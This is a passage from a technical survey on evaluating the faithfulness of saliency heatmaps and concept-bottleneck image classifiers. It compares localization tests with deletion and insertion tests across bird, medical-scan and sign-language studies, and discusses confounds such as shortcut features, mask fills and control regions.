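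The difference between the scores with and without a part measures how much the part mattered. Hesse and colleagues then add up the heat on each part and compare the two rankings of the five parts. They report the average rank correlation $\bar\rho$ on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{SD}=\frac{1+\bar\rho}{2}$$

A score of 0.5 therefore means no relation. Another test checks whether the heat moves as expected when the chosen class changes. It uses two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. The heatmap for each species should put more heat on the pair that species shares with the bird than the other species' heatmap does. Guessing would succeed half the time.

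The table includes BagNet, a network that uses only small patches, and a form of relevance propagation designed for transformers. The overall score also depends on whether the heatmap covers the parts that determine the class and avoids irrelevant ones.

| Network | Heatmap | Rank correlation with importance | Heat follows the class | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
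| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Relevance propagation | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| BagNet | Its own | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In ResNet-50, the amount of Grad-CAM heat on a part is almost unrelated to how much the part mattered. Gradient averaging cannot be the reason, because it makes no difference in this network. It can do harm in VGG16, yet Grad-CAM works much better there. Receptive fields may explain part of the difference, since those of VGG16's last convolutional layer are only 196 pixels wide. The experiment does not isolate this cause, though, and Hesse and colleagues suspect that coarse heatmaps also do poorly because the parts are small. Every method they tried on both networks scored higher overall on VGG16, so the score depends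 on the network as well as the heatmap.

Even an accurate heatmap would not reach a correlation of 1, because adding up the heat in each part favours large parts over small ones, and removing one part at a time ignores combinations. BagNet, whose heatmap is exact down to a small patch, reaches only 0.52. Grad-CAM's 0.10 on ResNet-50 is low even compared with that.

These figures do not carry over directly to photographs. The birds are simple cartoons, and the heatmaps explain species scores, not concept scores. The artificial species also combine their parts at random, whereas in nature a black head and a black wing often go together. Mixing evidence from several parts therefore helps a network more when it is trained on real birds, so misalignment could well be worse in CUB.

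Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 ProtoPNet boxes on these birds. Only 510 touched the same part as the training patch that the prototype represents. About a quarter (26.3%) touched no part, and 18.5% contained four or five of the five parts. A bird with its parts removed cannot be classified better than by guessing, which suggests that a prototype whose box touched no part either used evidence from outside the box or did not help to tell species apart. A more recent paper, *Tell me why* (2025), adapts the consistency and stability scores to these birds to use their precise part annotations.

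### Vision transformers

The transformer ViT-B/16 represents a 224 × 224 pixel photograph by 14 × 14 tokens, one vector for each patch. To make a Grad-CAM heatmap, the analyst arranges the tokens in a grid and treats them like the positions of a feature map. The grid is finer than ResNet-50's, but there is less reason to assume that each position represents the same place in the image. As Eshghi and colleagues note, convolution has locality built in, while attention in a transformer relates distant patches. A single attention layer can bring information from the head, the sky or any other patch into the token over the wing. Tokens can retain much of the information from their own patch, but the architecture does not require it.

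On the artificial birds, Grad-CAM's heat followed the class in only 48% of the transformer's tests, no better than guessing. Relevance propagation reached 95% on the same network, so the class scores did depend on the right parts, but Grad-CAM's heatmaps didn't show it. This makes it more plausible that the heatmap method partly caused the low transformer scores Huang and colleagues reported, although they tested other transformers and used Grad-CAM++.

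Newer results are consistent with this. In *Playing the Network Backward*, Grad-CAM was among the best methods in the pointing game on ResNet-50, but two forms of relevance propagation did best on ViT-B/16. The paper's own method treats the attention weights as fixed and follows only the values that the tokens pass on. It put 71.1% of the heat on the object, compared with 62.4% when it followed gradients through the whole attention block. But treating the weights as fixed ignores how a bird's head, for example, may influence attention to its wing. The targets were again whole objects rather than parts.

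### Networks that read only small patches

The surest way to know where a score comes from is to limit what each position can see. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, did this with BagNets, modified ResNets whose receptive fields are only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes features $f(P_{ij})$ for each small patch $P_{ij}$ separately, and the score is an average over the $Z$ patches plus a bias:

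$$y_c=b_c+\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} w_c^{\top} f(P_{ij})$$

This has the same form as CAM, but each term now depends only on a known patch of pixels. At the largest setting, the patch is 33 × 33 pixels, almost exactly the size of the square that each cell of an enlarged ResNet-50 heatmap appears to represent. Heat on the wing must then come from the wing or its immediate surroundings.

The restriction lowers accuracy somewhat. On ImageNet, the right class was in BagNet's top five for 80.5% of images with 17-pixel patches and close to 87.6% with 33-pixel patches, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. BagNets are also slower because they shrink their grids less, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for ResNet-50. On the artificial birds, BagNet matched ResNet-50's accuracy of 100%, but each part of those birds is a distinctive local cue. When Saralajew and colleagues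 used BagNets to audit bird concept models, the species accuracy recoverable from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%.

*CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) argues that the sacrifice may be unnecessary, because ordinary networks also learn to classify individual patches without being explicitly trained to. Its evidence is again a set of heatmaps, and a network that usually works locally may not do so for a particular photograph.

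Small patches also lack the information needed to judge some concepts. For example, CUB includes attributes that compare bill length with head length, which cannot be judged from a patch that shows only the tip of the bill. A BagNet can score such a concept well only by using another local cue that tends to accompany it, such as the colour of the bird's face.

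## Whether containing the part shows that the model relies on it

If the region for "black wing" contains the wing point in most photographs, it is tempting to conclude that the model predicts black wings from the wing. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The heatmap shows which places in the photograph raised the concept score.
2. The part point marks the evidence that a person would use to judge the concept.
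3. The regions contain the part point more often than chance would produce.
4. Nothing else in the regions explains the score.
5. Removing the part would lower the score.

Gradient averaging or wide receptive fields can make the first premise false, and labels that do not match the photograph can undermine the second. A good baseline can establish the third. But even if all three premises hold, the network's score could come mostly from something next to the wing, or could stay the same if the wing were removed. An inclusion test cannot detect either problem, because it records only whether a point lies inside a region.

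### Throat and breast in one region

The throat and breast of a small bird can be so close together on a 7 × 7 grid that one region contains both points. Suppose that a network with average pooling scores "white throat" with a bias of −4.5, and that only two positions have heat: 4 on the breast and 2.5 on the throat. The logit is 2, a probability of 88%. A region thresholded at half of the maximum heat includes both positions, so "white throat" passes.

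If each position depends only on its own part, hiding the throat lowers the probability to 38%, and hiding the breast lowers it to 12%. The region contains the throat, but hiding the breast lowers the probability more. The network may have learned to use white feathers anywhere on the bird's front as evidence of a white throat. To find out, an analyst would have to hide the breast too, or test the network on birds with a white breast and a dark throat.

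A fall in the score also does not show which property of the part the network used. Hiding a black wing removes its colour, shape and pattern together, so the score will also fall if the network recognizes the species from the wing's shape and has learned that this species has black wings. Separating colour from shape would require changing only the wing's colour.

### When the head stands in for the wing

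In many species, a black head and a black wing go together, so a network can predict wing colour from the head and be right nearly every time. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, prove a bound on how well such substitution can work. Suppose that a model already knows some concepts perfectly, and that $s$ of their values serve as clues to another concept. Each clue occurs with a probability of at least $\beta$, and when it occurs, it gives the right answer with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. Then a predictor that uses only the clues can reach an error of

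$$\epsilon\le\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

With five clues that each occur in half of the photographs and are right 95% of the time, the bound on the error rate is about 8% (0.05 + 0.03). The second term is the probability that no clue occurs, assuming the clues are independent. Features of the same species usually aren't independent, so the bound is too low for birds. Still, the predictor in the theorem reaches this accuracy without using the part it describes.

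More varied training data should weaken such substitutes. Raman and colleagues trained models on between a quarter and all of the concept combinations in their datasets. They compared photographs with the same label for a concept and recorded the largest difference in that concept's predicted score. The difference shrank as the number of combinations grew, for both birds and everyday scenes. However, ordinary prediction errors also contribute to this difference, so it does not measure only the use of wrong parts.

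They also tried to change concept scores by altering only pixels outside the concept's area. In artificial images, each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the others, so the shape at one position gave no clue about the shape at another. Even so, these changes could move the scores of seven-layer networks with perfect accuracy by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the search allowed any pixel values, so it showed what can change a score, which may have little to do with what produced the score in an ordinary image.

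### Where the peaks fall in a patch-limited model

Saralajew and colleagues studied substitution on real birds with a model whose heatmaps locate the evidence for each concept without Grad-CAM. The model uses a BagNet, so each feature depends on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels. At every position, the model computes the cosine similarity between a separate feature vector for each concept and a learned vector for that concept. The concept score is the highest similarity in the image, so the position of this peak shows exactly which patch produced the score. The model is trained with concept labels but no part points.

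One version was trained on species-level labels and another on image-level labels. A peak counts as correct if it lies within about 34 pixels of the part point in a 224 × 224 pixel image.

| Concepts about | Species-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so the 1% for tails is well below chance, and the peaks must be systematically somewhere else. Saralajew and colleagues found them mostly on the head, even for concepts about the body and the wing. The head is often the easiest way to recognize the species, and the species determines every concept when labels are assigned per species.

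This also makes the 80% for head concepts less impressive. If the heatmap highlights the head for almost every concept, "black crown" will pass whether or not the model uses the crown's colour. The gap between 80% for the head and 18% for the body reveals this problem, which is hidden in the two versions' overall scores of 42% and 48%.

A generous tolerance would have hidden even more. When Saralajew and colleagues accepted peaks within 112 pixels of the part point, a circle that covers up to 79% of the image, both versions scored about 95%.

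They also tested whether the model distinguishes between two concepts with the same description but different parts, such as "white throat" and "white breast". The test checks whether the peak for one concept lies closer to its own part than to the other's. Guessing would succeed half the time. The version trained on species-level labels succeeded in 51.9% of cases and the version trained on image-level labels in 56.9%. Image-level labels helped, but the model still barely distinguished between parts that share a colour or pattern.

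Because these tests cover only correctly predicted concepts, they don't show what causes false predictions. The version trained on image-level labels also predicted concepts less accurately, matching its own labels on 74.8% of image–concept pairs, compared with 90.4% for the other version. Part of that gap comes from noise in the labels.

Limiting the model to small patches removed much of the species information from its concept scores, but a linear classifier could still identify the species from those scores in 43% of cases. As a rough reference for how much would be reasonable, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotators' image-level answers alone and reached at most 37.5%. Training the patch-limited model on concepts and species together raised species recovery from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. So training on species can add information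 to the concept scores that the concept labels do not support, even in a model that reads only small patches.

### Hiding the part

To test whether concept scores respond to the part, Saralajew and colleagues blurred it in the photograph and measured how far the score fell. They compared the patch-limited model with a concept embedding model (CEM), which gives each concept a vector as well as a score and predicts the species from the vectors. Both used species-level labels. As controls, they blurred a random area and a part unrelated to the concept. If $s(x)$ is the original score, the effect specific to the part is

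$$\big[s(x)-s(x_{\text{part hidden}})\big]-\big[s(x)-s(x_{\text{control hidden}})\big]=s(x_{\text{control hidden}})-s(x_{\text{part hidden}})$$

The table shows the average falls. Those for the controls follow from the differences that they report.

| | Patch-limited model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Range of possible scores | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Fall with the matching part hidden | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Fall with an unrelated part hidden | 0.284 | 0.031 |
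| Fall with a random area hidden | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Predicted species changes when the matching part is hidden | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The two models' scores have different scales, so 0.437 and 0.034 are not directly comparable. Within the patch-limited model, hiding the matching part had about 1.5 times the effect of hiding an unrelated part. In the CEM, the two effects were almost the same.

The average for the patch-limited model again combines different results for different parts. Hiding the head lowered head concept scores by 0.755, while hiding another part lowered that part's concept scores by only 0.135. This agrees with the positions of the peaks. The concept scores depend on local evidence, but for the wing or the tail that evidence is often on the head.

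Hiding the part barely changed the CEM's concept scores, yet it altered the species prediction in almost a fifth of cases. The species prediction can use information in the vectors that the scores lack. A linear classifier given only the scores reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the model. Someone who inspected the concept scores would therefore often not see why the predicted species had changed. The small falls in the scores may also partly reflect the probability scale.

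Raman and colleagues had found much the same when they blacked out the pixels around each part point. They masked pixels up to 30% of the image's width away, but only those closer to that part than to any other. The table gives the average change in the concept score on CUB. A probabilistic bottleneck model represents each concept by a distribution over vectors instead of a single vector.

| Model | Matching part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
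|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |

In one of their examples, blacking out the tail leaves the prediction of tail colour unchanged, and they conclude that the models infer it from the body or the head. The near-identical columns support this, but they would also arise if the networks reacted to any black patch. The averages also include concepts absent from the photograph. Hiding a black wing should hardly change the score for "red wing", which was already close to 0, so these cases make a model seem less sensitive than it is. The comparison by Saralajew and colleagues avoids this by testing only concepts present in the photograph.

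On photographs of everyday objects, hiding the matching object changed the standard model's scores by 0.144, and hiding a different object changed them by 0.095. This difference is much clearer than the one for birds. One likely reason is that a bowl appears without a spoon far more often than a crow's head appears without its wing.

### Evidence from the part and the background

A network may use the part and something outside the bird at the same time. Consider a photograph of a cormorant in front of water, and a network in which the wing and the water each add 6 to the logit of "black wing". The heatmap is equally hot in both places, so the wing passes at every threshold. How much the network needs the wing depends on the bias, which the heatmap does not show:

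| | Bias of −4 | Bias of −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 99.97% | 88% |
| Wing hidden, water visible | 88% | 2% |
| Water hidden, wing visible | 88% | 2% |

With a bias of −4, either the wing or the water is enough for a confident prediction, so hiding the wing barely changes the probability. With a bias of −10, a confident prediction requires both. A test that measures only the change in probability when the wing is hidden would therefore show strong reliance only with the bias of −10, although the logit falls by 6 in both cases. Reporting the change in the logit as well avoids this particular confusion.

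Research on explaining text classifiers calls these two kinds of test comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after removing the highlighted evidence, and the explanation counts as faithful if the fall is large. Sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else, and the explanation counts as faithful if the fall is small. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. They argue that requiring an explanation to reflect the model's behaviour doesn't determine which test to use, so the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose. To find out whether the network will predict black wings for any bird near water, a researcher should hide the wing and keep the water. To find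 out whether it would still recognize a black wing in a forest, they should keep the wing and hide the water.

Brain scans are a real case where the background may matter. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour in 3,064 scans from 233 patients. Earlier research on this dataset had shown that the tumour type can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice.

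One study compared ordinary training with a method that adds a loss on the Grad-CAM heatmaps. The loss encourages a heatmap to flip when its scan is flipped, for instance, and to differ from the heatmaps of other scans. The training uses no tumour outlines. The study measured localization with the pointing game and the heat share, and faithfulness with three other measures. A deletion curve tracks the class probability as pixels are removed, hottest first, so a faithful heatmap should have a small area under the curve. An insertion curve starts from an altered image and restores the hottest pixels first, so a large area is better. IROF removes whole patches of similar pixels, and higher values are better.

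| Measure | Better if | Ordinary training | With the heatmap loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Higher | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Heat share in the tumour | Higher | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localization scores rose, while one faithfulness measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localization is not evidence of better faithfulness. The results do not show that faithfulness declined either. The changes in insertion and deletion are similar to or smaller than the variation between the five patient splits, and all training runs used the same random seed. The two columns also describe different networks. If one network is less affected by missing pixels than the other, its deletion area will be larger even with an equally good heatmap.

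The results are most striking for scans of pituitary tumours. Both networks classified more than 94% of them correctly, but the heatmap's peak lay in the tumour in only 7.1% of cases with ordinary training and 12.7% with the heatmap loss. With ordinary training, the deletion area for these scans was 0.07, which means the probability collapsed soon after the hottest pixels were removed, and almost all of those pixels were outside the tumour. This would be expected if the network recognized the tumour type from its surroundings. But the insertion area was also low, at 0.43, so the probability may fall after almost any change to the scan. Removing random pixels would have shown which explanation is right, but the study did not include this control.

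### A sharper heatmap that is less faithful

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, included a random control. They trained a small network to recognize 38 hand signs and compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ heatmaps lie tightly on the fingers, which distinguish one sign from another, while the Grad-CAM heatmaps cover the whole hand and some of its surroundings. Most people would probably say that the sharper heatmaps explain the prediction better, and a test that penalizes heat away from the fingers would score them higher.

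The table shows the areas under the curves for 200 test images.

| Order of the pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Both methods clearly beat the random order, but Grad-CAM does better on both tests. Ahmed and Syfullah explain that their network combines evidence from the whole hand, so a heatmap restricted to the fingers leaves out some of the evidence the network used.

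They also multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, which darkens the cold areas. The network's confidence then fell by an average of 97.4% with Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% with Grad-CAM. This comparison is less convincing because a compact heatmap leaves less of the photograph visible, which would lower the confidence more anyway. The curves avoid this bias because the same number of pixels is removed or restored for every method.

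Heatmaps can also have similar localization scores but differ in faithfulness. On chest X-rays, a method proposed in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) did about as well as Grad-CAM in the pointing game and slightly worse on IoU. Its deletion area was 0.269, compared with 0.332 for Grad-CAM.

### Problems with deletion tests

These comparisons treat deletion as the better measure of what the network used, but deletion also has weaknesses. Blacking out part of a photograph produces an image unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the score may be a reaction to the blacked-out area rather than to the loss of the part. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows an example in which convolutional networks predict the wrong class whichever small part of the image is masked. The networks seem to respond more to the pattern of the mask than to what remains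 visible.

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that removing random 16 × 16 pixel patches lowered accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first. If accuracy fell only because information was lost, removing the most important regions first should lower it faster. Scattered patches create many artificial edges, which may do more damage than one large hole in an important region.

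Another problem with masking is that a mask that follows the wing's outline leaves its shape visible, so the network can still recognize it. A rectangular mask avoids this but usually covers some of the breast or background too. Hesse and colleagues avoid both problems by using artificial birds with removable wings, but this can't be done with ordinary photographs.

The result also depends on what replaces the part's pixels. A blurred wing, for example, keeps much of its colour unless the blur is strong enough to mix in the surroundings. This is a weakness of the blurring test by Saralajew and colleagues, since many CUB concepts are colours. If blurring the wing lowers the score for "black wing" only slightly, the model could be ignoring the wing, or the blurred wing could still look black.

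In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured the effect of the fill using a transformer that classifies breast scans. They replaced patches with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value, or the lowest value in the scan. In a fourth version, they blocked attention to the patches so that the network ignored them. The table gives the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights and gradients across a transformer's layers.

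| Order of the patches | Dark | Lowest value | Bright | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the dark fill, Grad-CAM is almost no better than a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. With attention blocked, both are far better than random. Poolpol and colleagues emphasize that the ranking of the methods depends on the fill, but the two best methods are so close that their order means little. The difference between each method and a random order matters more. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the way masks affect it may not be typical of better networks. Blocking attention seems the cleanest way to remove a patch, but it is not available for convolutional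 networks.

The choice of fill does not always change the conclusion. When Raman and colleagues filled the hidden area with the average pixel values of the training images instead of black, hiding the matching part still had about the same effect as hiding an unrelated one.

Because masks have effects of their own, a deletion test needs control masks. For models that answer questions about images, *AnswerMap* (2026) removes either the region that the heatmap marks or a random region of the same size, asks the question again, and compares how often the answer changes. In the polyp study by Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, random blanking had the larger effect on the high-scoring images and also across all 1,000 images, where it lowered the polyp logit by 0.56 on average, while blanking Grad-CAM's hottest pixels raised it by 0.36. The researchers caution that the grey areas can create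 unnatural edges, so the rise does not prove that the network never used the hot region.

A random area is too weak a control for bird parts because it often lies on the sky or a branch. In the patch-limited model, hiding a random area lowered the score by 0.082, while hiding an unrelated part lowered it by 0.284. A fall of 0.2 after hiding the wing would therefore seem specific to the wing when compared with the random area, but not when compared with the unrelated part. The deletion test on LCBM used neither control.

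Even with good controls, hiding one part at a time misses the network's reliance on parts that provide the same evidence. If either the head or the wing is enough for the network to predict "black wing", hiding only one of them changes the prediction little. Hiding both reveals the dependence, but it also removes more of the bird and makes the image more unusual.

### The case for localization tests

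Localization tests use heatmaps of the network's calculation on the unaltered photograph, so they avoid the problems of unnatural inputs and of choosing a fill. Computing the heatmaps takes only one forward pass for the photograph and one backward pass for each concept. A deletion curve in steps of 5%, as in the study of breast scans, requires about 20 altered images for every heatmap. The polyp study used another 20 per image for its random control.

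The localization test saves less computation if the analyst only wants to hide whole parts. One forward pass gives the scores of all the concepts, so hiding each of CUB's 15 parts once takes at most 15 extra passes per photograph. Both tests also require part annotations. The main advantage of the localization test is then that the analyst does not have to decide how to hide a part or what to compare the result with.

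Localization tests can also expose gross errors. In the patch-limited model, the positions of the peaks alone showed that the model was using the head in place of the body, the wing and the tail, and hiding the parts later confirmed it. The result was so clear partly because the peak in that model is the source of the score. With an ordinary ResNet, heat on the head is only a reason to suspect the same problem, but it suggests hiding the head next. A deletion test that hides only the wing can show that the score hardly depends on the wing, but not what it depends on instead.
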